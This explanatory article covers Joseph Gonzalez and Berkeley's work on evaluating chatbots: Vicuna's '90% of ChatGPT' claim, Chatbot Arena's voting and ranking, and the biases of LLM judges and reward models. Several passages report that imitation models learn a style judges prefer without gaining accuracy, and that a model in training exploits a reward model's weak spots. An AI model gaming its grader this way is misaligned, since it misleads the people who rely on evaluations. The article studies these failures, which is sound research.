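# Joseph Gonzalez on open model evaluation, Chatbot Arena and LLM-as-a-judge

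## Who is Joseph Gonzalez, and why did his group start grading chatbots?

Joseph E. Gonzalez, who goes by Joey, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on machine learning systems, the software that trains large models and runs them for users. In 2023, students he advised built a chatbot and needed to find out how good it was. Their attempts led to two of the most widely used ways of comparing language models. In one, a strong model grades the answers of other models. The other is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

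A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Gonzalez called it "a powerful machine for guessing" in the Firebolt podcast interview *Professors Joe Hellerstein and Joseph Gonzalez on LLMs*. Grading one is hard because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a cover letter or advice, has no single right answer.

### A systems researcher

Gonzalez studied computer science at Caltech and received his doctorate in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in 2012, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021). Graphical models, which represent a problem as a network of variables connected by probabilities, were the respected tool at the time. He and his colleagues made fun of neural networks, he recalled in an August 2023 interview, SuperDataScience's *SDS 707*. His doctoral work led to GraphLab, a system for running computations on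 very large graphs, and in 2013 he co-founded a company around it. Customers had messy data and no obvious graph, so the company broadened its product. It changed its name to Dato and then to Turi, and Apple bought it for $200 million.

He had meanwhile come to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher, and he joined the faculty in 2016. Much of his group's work there, including the Clipper system, was on model serving, which means getting a trained model's predictions to users quickly. He helped found Berkeley's RISE lab, which studies real-time and secure AI systems, and its Sky Computing lab, which works on running programs across several cloud providers. An undated AI Council speaker biography, *Joseph Gonzalez*, lists him as co-director of both labs and as co-founder and head of AI at RunLLM, a startup that began in 2020 as Aqueduct.

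His circle at Berkeley also produced several other language-model projects. vLLM serves a model to many users at once without wasting graphics-chip memory. SGLang speeds up programs that call a model many times. Gorilla trains models to operate other software through programming interfaces, and MemGPT extends a model's memory by moving text in and out of the limited span it can read at once. In *Inferact Launched*, Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) announced a company to develop vLLM, with $150 million in funding and Gonzalez among the founding members.

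Students led most of this work, including Vicuna, the chatbot that started the grading. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the post that introduced it, credits nine students and lists Gonzalez as one of three advisers, with Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Eric Xing. Gonzalez and the students created LMSYS, the Large Model Systems Organization, around the launch because they had collaborators at other universities and did not want to attribute the work to any one Berkeley lab.

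### How Vicuna came about

Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a base model. It was trained on a great deal of text and could continue a passage, but in Gonzalez's words it "doesn't really speak, doesn't chat". Getting a base model to behave like an assistant takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, which costs money, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, usually with the help of a second model trained to predict their preferences.

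A Stanford group found a cheaper way to do this. Gonzalez says Carlos Guestrin, who had supervised his doctorate, led the group. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, fine-tuned LLaMA on them to create Alpaca, and published the training scripts.

The Berkeley students thought they could build a better model with better data. ShareGPT was a website where people posted ChatGPT conversations they had found funny or useful, so its users had already done some of the selecting. The students downloaded about 70,000 of these conversations, roughly 800 megabytes, through the site's public interface. They converted the web formatting back to plain text markup, threw out some inappropriate or poor samples, and cut long conversations into pieces short enough for the model. Then they ran a modified version of the Alpaca scripts. The main changes were to train on whole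 conversations instead of single exchanges, to count only the chatbot's side when computing the training error, and to raise the maximum text length from 512 tokens (word fragments) to 2,048. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight graphics chips and cost around $300. Gonzalez remembered the project as a hack over a few days of spring break.

The students who led the Vicuna effort were systems students, and part of their motive was to try the training and serving tools they were writing on a realistic job. This helps explain how the group came to evaluation. It had a model and wanted a quick way to score it, and nobody had set out to build a science of evaluation.

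### What "90% of ChatGPT quality" rested on

The usual way to get such a number is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions and a method for scoring the answers. MMLU, probably the best known in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Gonzalez told SuperDataScience that none of the standard benchmarks was very good for this, because they tested recall of simple facts and left out conversation and open-ended creative requests. LMSYS also said that the test set Stanford used for Alpaca was too easy to separate the best chatbots, and that a model might have seen a public benchmark's questions during training.

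The students' idea was to ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to do the marking. A model in this role is an LLM judge. They set up eight categories, among them roleplay, estimation problems, coding and mathematics, and had GPT-4 itself help write ten questions for each. They collected answers from five chatbots. For each question they put Vicuna's answer and one rival's answer into a single prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Each question thus gave a pairwise comparison, a verdict on which of two answers to the same prompt is better (ties allowed), as well as two scores. Adding the scores over all 80 questions gave these totals:

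| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as a share of opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The famous figure is the last cell, rounded down. It is a ratio of total points, and GPT-4 seems to have hardly used the bottom half of the scale. Even plain LLaMA, which had no training as an assistant, averaged 6.4 out of 10. On such a scale, most models will score a high percentage of most others' totals. Head to head, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer better than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions, and Vicuna's equal or better on the other 45%. Vicuna's total also varied between 638 and 704 depending on which rival it was compared with. If the students reused the same 80 Vicuna answers each time, as their description suggests, then GPT-4 was scoring them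 partly by comparison with the rival's answers.

When LMSYS published the "90%" figure, it added an asterisk and, in the note below, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The students also reported that GPT-4 was poor at judging coding and mathematics, two of the things they had asked it to judge. But the number spread without the footnote, and LMSYS itself omits the asterisk where it lists the post in the project notes for its own software.

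Another flaw, discovered only afterwards, worked against Vicuna. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer it read first, and the students had always put the competitor's answer first. Gonzalez said in August that Vicuna would have beaten GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, if they had reversed the order. He presented this as bad luck, but it is also fairly damaging to the original measurement, because the ranking depended on which answer came first. The group's 2023 study of LLM judges later measured this bias and others.

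Gonzalez said his first response to the GPT-4 grades was that the group should check whether they matched a human judge's. The group had little money to pay raters, so it built a website and tried to make rating enough of a game that strangers would do it for free. Another attraction was that the public would bring its own questions, including "the crazy stuff that people might come up with". LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in May 2023, about a month after Vicuna. Gonzalez said the early votes were "pretty consistent" with GPT-4's grades.

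### The "False Promise" critique

That agreement is reassuring only if people notice when a chatbot is wrong. In the same month, another Berkeley group published evidence that they often do not. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined model imitation, which means fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. If imitation worked as well as its promoters believed, open models could always catch up cheaply with closed ones. Gudibande and colleagues cited Vicuna's 90% as one of the claims that had spread this belief. Several of them had themselves just built Koala, a chatbot of the same type, and LMSYS had thanked three of them in the Vicuna post for their advice.

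They trained a series of imitation models from GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The largest source was ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared pairs of answers to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested the models on benchmarks with checkable answers: MMLU, a coding test, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia.

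The crowd workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the same training did not improve benchmark scores and sometimes lowered them. The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for Natural Questions. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it, against 31 for ChatGPT. Training it instead on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of that kind of question raised its score to 27. Imitation could therefore teach a narrow skill, but training on a broad range of ChatGPT conversations did not make the model more knowledgeable. Adding more conversations did not help, but using a larger base model did.

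The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% with imitation training. Asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowd workers with no expertise and little time had no good way to spot such errors. GPT-4's grades of the same models showed the same trends as the crowd's, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

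Gudibande and colleagues could not rule out that ChatGPT had seen some benchmark questions in training, which would inflate the gap, and they tried only plain fine-tuning, not RLHF. Imitation also made the models less toxic and somewhat better at summarising news. By 2024 the researchers had softened their conclusion. The first version of the paper flatly called imitation "a false promise", but the second granted that it was useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. The 70% figure, however, excludes coding, one of the imitation models' weak subjects, because the researchers removed coding questions that crowd workers could not review reliably.

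They never tested Vicuna, but their main model had the same base and much the same data, and cleaner formatting is unlikely to have added facts that LLaMA lacked. The comparisons with LLaMA and Alpaca mostly remain valid, because they measured how well a model behaves as an assistant, and fine-tuning does change that. The claim of "90% of ChatGPT quality" does not hold up if quality includes being right. Gonzalez could fairly reply that he had set aside tests like Natural Questions and MMLU because they miss what chat is about, but asking factual questions is also part of chatting.

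The two groups also drew different conclusions. Gonzalez concluded that data matters, and he thought Google did have a lasting advantage over open models in its data and the intelligent use of it. Gudibande and colleagues put the advantage in the base model, and warned that a company relying on an off-the-shelf model plus its own fine-tuning data would be comparatively easy to copy. These views are more compatible than they sound. Vicuna, Alpaca and Koala all started from LLaMA, so the differences between them came mostly from fine-tuning data, whereas ChatGPT started from a much stronger base model. The models are long obsolete, and the size of that gap applies only to 2023.

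By August, Gonzalez was making part of the critics' point himself. He told SuperDataScience that GPT-4 rates writing like its own more highly, and that open models trained on ShareGPT conversations had learned to write like it. He said this might be why Meta's newer Llama 2, which he believed had not been trained on such data, was scoring lower than he expected.

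## How far can a language model be trusted to judge other models?

After Vicuna, the Berkeley group had a cheap way to grade chatbots but little evidence that the grades meant anything. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLM judges with people in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a paper with 13 authors, including Gonzalez. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. However, that figure leaves out about a third of the verdicts, and it measures agreement with people rather than correctness.

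### MT-Bench and three ways to judge

For the study, the group wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with ten in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up to test whether a chatbot can carry on a conversation. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

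Besides pairwise comparison, an LLM judge can use single-answer grading, in which it scores one answer out of ten, or reference-guided grading, which adds a worked solution to the prompt and helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and 20 make 190. Single-answer grading scales better, but it may miss small differences, and its scores may drift if the judge model changes. The group used it for the MT-Bench score, which is GPT-4's average mark over all 160 turns.

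### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

Six models, from GPT-4 down to plain LLaMA, answered the questions. Fifty-eight human judges, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call the judges experts, meaning that they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, not that they specialized in each subject, since they voted on random questions. The researchers also sampled 3,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena.

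The agreement rate is the chance that two judges give the same verdict on a random question. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the group counted a flipped verdict as a tie. Two judges who picked at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would agree a third of the time, or half the time without ties. The MT-Bench rows below are for the first turn.

| Judges compared | Agreement with ties (chance 33%) | Agreement without ties (chance 50%) |
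|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and an expert, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and an expert, MT-Bench | 60% | 85% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a voter, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

The "over 80%" is agreement without ties, which excludes every comparison that either judge called a tie and every one where GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. For GPT-4 and the experts, that removes 484 of 1,343 votes. These exclusions raise the scores of weaker judges even more. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, agreed with Arena voters 53% of the time with ties and 84% without them. The 84% is close to GPT-4's score, but it covers fewer than half of the votes.

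A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as Zheng and colleagues point out in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that answers A matches two of the three people. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would have matched individual experts 81% of the time with ties included and 90% without them. GPT-4 therefore had room to improve, mostly in recognising when two answers were about equally good.

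When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation. The experts called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It might also mean that GPT-4 writes persuasive explanations, and the study can't distinguish the two.

Agreement also depended heavily on how closely matched the models were, rising from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Many of the comparisons were easy because the pool included weaker models, LLaMA and Alpaca. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is comparing a close pair, so the 70% figure applies.

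### Why agreement is not correctness

An agreement rate measures how well a judge predicts somebody's preference. If people and GPT-4 both like long, confident answers, they can pick the same wrong answer, which raises the agreement rate. Gudibande and colleagues had seen something similar with imitation models.

In one of the group's own experiments, GPT-4 gave nearly equal grades to two models whose scores on the knowledge test MMLU differed by almost ten points. The group fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations and another on a dataset with about 77 times as much text. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 graded, the small dataset raised LLaMA's score from 2.74 to 5.95, and the large one raised it to 6.00. On MMLU, the small dataset raised the score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the large one raised it to 47.1. Zheng and colleagues concluded that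 a little data can quickly teach a model the style GPT-4 prefers, and they recommended running both kinds of test.

### The measured biases, and what helps

To measure position bias, the group had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, since even people might struggle to tell such answers apart. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and plain LLaMA instead, GPT-4 was consistent 99% of the time.

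The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence the judgment, but it had little effect. A shorter prompt without the instruction lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%. Asking for two scores instead of a verdict, as the students had done for Vicuna, increased the bias toward the first answer, which GPT-4 then favoured in 46% of pairs. This fits Gonzalez's complaint that Vicuna had lost points by going second.

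One of the paper's examples shows how a swap works, using answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna to a question about business etiquette in Japan.

1. With GPT-3.5's answer first, GPT-4 chose it as "more detailed", citing its advice on dress code and language.
2. With Vicuna's answer first, GPT-4 chose that one as "more detailed", citing its advice on titles and eye contact.
3. The verdicts conflict, so the group's rule makes the result a tie. An answer wins only if GPT-4 prefers it in both orders.

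The rule doubles the cost. A cheaper option is to randomise the order and let the bias average out over many questions, which Gonzalez also suggested in the SuperDataScience interview. The group also tried adding three sample judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but hardly changed its agreement with people.

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. The group took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. GPT-4 therefore rarely favored crude repetition, but it could still favor longer answers in general, and later work found that a newer version did.

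The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. According to the paper, the data were too limited to establish whether the models favour their own answers. Gonzalez was less cautious in the interview, where he compared GPT-4's preference for its own style to rereading one of his own papers and finding it well written.

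When GPT-4 judged answers to math problems, those answers could mislead it, even on problems it could solve. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct answer is $280, which GPT-4 found when asked the question separately. As a judge, it read one answer of $115 and another of $295, correctly listed the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295.

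GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, although it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers into its own working. Having GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the answers, then adding its solution to the judging prompt as a reference, reduced them to 3. This last method should help much less on problems that the judge can't solve.

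Gonzalez said in the interview that GPT-4 has "some very peculiar biases", that such experiments need care, and that the group had "since fixed that". The claim of a fix is fair for answer order and partly true for mathematics, but the 2023 paper offered no remedy for length bias or self-preference.

### Harder questions from real traffic

Good models soon scored too close together on MT-Bench, so in 2024 the group built a replacement from questions that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, a program that picks out the hard questions. Gonzalez is again a co-author.

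BenchBuilder grouped 200,000 prompts into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. BenchBuilder dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. These 500 prompts are the Arena-Hard benchmark. For each prompt, an LLM judge compares a model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, switching the order of the answers the second time. Evaluating a model this way costs about $20.

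Li and colleagues measured the improvement by separability, the share of model pairs whose scores had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. They computed the intervals by resampling the judgments. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 models, and MT-Bench separated 22.6%. A benchmark can separate models confidently and still rank them in the wrong order, so Li and colleagues also compared the rankings with the one from Chatbot Arena's votes. The rank correlation was 93.2% for Arena-Hard, only slightly above MT-Bench's 89.9%. The 98.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a comparison that applied style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, to both the votes and the LLM judgments.

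Style control matters because the judge was easy to influence. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. The choice of judge also made a large difference. With Claude 3 Opus judging the same answers, the rank correlation with Arena fell to 77%. Using GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together gave a correlation of 96.5% and reduced the tendency to rank OpenAI's models too high.

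### Judges that train other models

A biased judge does more harm when its scores are used to train a model. In RLHF, those scores usually come from a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how much people would like the answer. The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and see whether people prefer the result, but that is slow and expensive. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for cheaper measurements that predict the result, and built a benchmark from them called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Gonzalez also co-authored this paper.

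PPE uses 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 strong models. It also uses five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Four models answered each question 32 times. Frick and colleagues discarded the questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, then tested whether a reward model scored the correct answers higher. A model's right and wrong answers to the same question often look alike, so a reward model can't rely much on style to tell them apart.

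LLM judges did a version of the same task in which each pair had one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50% on average. In the table, Athene-RM-70B is a reward model, and the other two are LLM judges using Arena-Hard's instructions.

| Grader | Knowledge | Maths | Science | Coding | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
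| Claude 3.5 | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 81% | 57% | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In coding, both LLM judges were close to guessing. Sijun Tan and colleagues at Berkeley also used pairs with one objectively correct answer in JudgeBench, another 2024 test, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. Those models are long out of date, but the tests showed that the high agreement rates of 2023 were weak evidence that a judge could spot the right answer.

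Even agreement with voters looked lower once all the competitors were strong. GPT-4o matched 68% of the votes in PPE, compared with 87% for GPT-4 in 2023, though part of the drop is due to counting, because PPE left out only the ties that voters declared. Yet GPT-4o's verdicts ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as the votes did, with a rank correlation of 96%. Mistakes about single answers mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias shared across those comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers, does not.

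For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train separate copies of one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first had Llama generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's top-ranked answer with a lower-ranked one chosen at random. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pushes a model towards the preferred answer in each pair and away from the other. They put the nine copies into Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 blind votes.

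The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on Arena's scale. The untrained original scored 1178, so the best copy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, within the margin of error. The copy trained with Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model, scored lowest.

The best predictor that took little compute was accuracy on the human votes, meaning how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the voter preferred. Its correlation with the copies' Arena scores was 0.77, rising to 0.80 when the researchers looked at each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest this is because a language model in training will exploit any weak spot. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models overall barely predicted the copies' scores, presumably because training works on individual answers. Among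 the subjects with checkable answers, mathematics was the best predictor. For top reward models, scores on RewardBench, the existing benchmark, correlated negatively with the copies' Arena scores.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked it from a large grid of metrics and subjects. The test also favours the winning metric, because the predictor and the outcome are both Arena votes. After style control, the human-vote metrics predicted slightly less well, while the correctness metrics predicted as well as before. Frick and colleagues also warn that other training methods might need different things from a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure in general, because it treats every error as harmful, although errors affect training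 in different ways.

### Judging work with no answer key

Models have improved a lot since 2023, and GPT-4's arithmetic mistakes no longer show what a judge can do. But some of the old weaknesses remain when nobody can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by an Anthropic model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked that proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

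Reversing the order of two proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders stops the order from deciding the result, but it can't make up for a model's poor judgment. When Baig and colleagues averaged this way, the models with the largest shifts still tended to score worst.

The human judgments are not very reliable either. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so TASTE covers the minority of cases that people found fairly clear. A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal in the first round. Even if a model matched human judges on this kind of question, that would be a weak reason to trust it.

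Gonzalez and his collaborators have kept using LLM judges, with people checking them on the specific task. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which he co-wrote, Mert Cemri and colleagues had human annotators label what went wrong in teams of AI agents, then checked an LLM judge against those labels before using it on a larger set of failures.

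## What do crowd votes on chatbot answers measure?

The group checked its LLM judges against people, many of whom were visitors to Chatbot Arena. Each vote there records which of two answers a visitor preferred. With enough votes, the site can rank models credibly, and experts who vote more carefully produce a similar ranking. But visitors reward long, well-formatted answers, overlook factual errors and, according to Gonzalez, mark models down for declining to answer.

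### From a prompt to a vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. Gonzalez is one of the paper's 11 authors. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and can continue the conversation with both models at once before voting for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The group filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name, because they are no longer blind.

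By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange. About 77% were in English. The group sorted the prompts by topic into 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. The prompts therefore cover a much wider range of topics than the 80 fixed questions of MT-Bench, and developers can't train a model in advance on questions that visitors haven't written yet.

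### From votes to a ranking

At first the site used Elo, the rating system from chess. After each game, Elo moves points from the loser to the winner, and more of them when the result is a surprise. Gonzalez explained in the SuperDataScience interview that Elo suits chess, where people play all over the world, need to update their scores without a central record, and get better or worse over time. Chatbot Arena has all its results in one place, and its models mostly don't change. Elo scores also depend on the order in which the votes arrive, which is a drawback if the models are fixed.

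The group therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor one strength score and fits all the scores at once, choosing those that make the recorded votes most probable. Gonzalez already knew of this alternative in August 2023, but said such methods were "not as cool" and that the Elo name had stuck. On the site's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

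If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.56. A's chance of winning a vote is then 1/1.56, or 64%. A model with a 100-point lead therefore still loses about one vote in three, even though the lead looks large on a leaderboard.

The formula assumes that rating gaps add up, and the paper's win rates allow a rough check. GPT-4-Turbo beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in 68% of votes between the two, equivalent to a gap of 131 points. The June version beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 59%, equivalent to 63 points. The sum, 194 points, predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo 75% of the time. The actual rate was 77%.

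Each score has a confidence interval, and the method for computing it works in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula isn't exactly right. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models can share a rank. In an analysis of 213,576 votes, GPT-4-Turbo was clearly first, but the group's Vicuna-33B could have been anywhere from 7th to 25th.

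Chiang and colleagues also designed a rule for choosing which models to pair. It picks a pair more often when an extra vote would do more to reduce the uncertainty about that pair's win rate, so it favours close contests and pairs with few votes. The scoring then gives less weight to each vote on a frequently shown pair, so that these pairs don't dominate. In a simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores, so the rule did little to improve the ranking.

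The group also tested a way to detect junk voters by comparing each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. They tried it on 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 ordinary users. The stricter setting caught 13 of the junk voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

### Do careful judges agree with the crowd?

To check the votes, the group took 160 comparisons from each of two match-ups and gave them to Berkeley graduate students. These experts didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, looking up facts with a search engine.

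| | GPT-4-Turbo vs Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo vs GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees with expert 1 | 73% | 74% |
| Crowd agrees with expert 2 | 78% | 83% |
| The experts agree with each other | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts | 89% and 87% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence of decent vote quality. The evidence is weak because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these comparisons whoever was judging. Two people who never read the answers, but picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama as often as the crowd and expert 1 did, would agree about 75% of the time, leaving ties aside. That is slightly more than the 73% of the time that the crowd and expert 1 actually agreed. The second match-up is stronger evidence, because the crowd agreed with the two experts 74% and 83% of the time, while the same calculation gives 67% and 71%.

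The experts also favoured the stronger model more often than the crowd did, enough to raise its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 200 points to between 270 and 370. Careless voting by the crowd should produce this kind of difference, because random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order.

*So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation whose committee Gonzalez chaired, reports a later check that covered many more match-ups. It looked at the site's image section, where visitors ask about pictures. Doctoral students judged 516 comparisons spread over the different pairs of models. Excluding ties, users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. A ranking computed from the experts' labels had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from the public votes.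 So the crowd's overall ranking seems fairly trustworthy, at least as a guide to what more careful people prefer.

### What a vote can miss

As with LLM judges, mistakes distort a ranking when voters share them. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between crowd and experts to users making errors or overlooking false statements. If one model states falsehoods more persuasively than another, collecting more votes won't correct its score.

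Gonzalez described another such mistake in the SuperDataScience interview. Google's PaLM often lost to Dolly, an early open chatbot that he called "a really bad model", because Dolly would answer anything, right or wrong, while PaLM would say that it didn't know or had no opinion. He suspected that Llama 2 was losing votes for the same reason. He thought developers should aim for more answers like PaLM's, but that "these benchmarks don't pick up" their value. He suggested asking voters to consider whether declining to answer was the better response, and creating separate sections for subjects such as code.

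He gave no figures, and his examples mix cases that deserve different treatment. A model does something useful when it admits it doesn't know or refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but it fails when it refuses a harmless request. The vote doesn't distinguish these cases, because in all of them the visitor sees one answer and one refusal.

Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that chat on a public website may not resemble specialised or commercial use. They also said that the ranking covers helpfulness but not safety. In slides for the 2024 ICML conference, they called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Satisfaction is a reasonable description of what the site measures, but a person can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

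### Style control

Gonzalez also said in 2023 that models' answers kept getting longer because people tended to prefer more words, which surprised him. The site began to correct for this in 2024, when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control. This was the work of Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and Gonzalez did not contribute to it.

The Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with one term for each model. Style control adds four more terms for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' combined total, so a 20-token gap is tiny between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02) but large between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60, or 0.33). The regression estimates the strength of every model and the effect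 of every style feature together.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but the longer answer wins 58% of votes. The odds are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 56. A model that always writes the longer answer would lead by 56 points because of length alone. With style control, the regression's length term accounts for those points, and the two models get equal scores. The regression can estimate the effect of length because the length gap varies from vote to vote, even between the same two models.

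In the real data length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer longer than its rival by one standard deviation gained about 43 points. The ranks moved as follows, with "hard prompts" meaning a category of more demanding questions:

| Model | Overall, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
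|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
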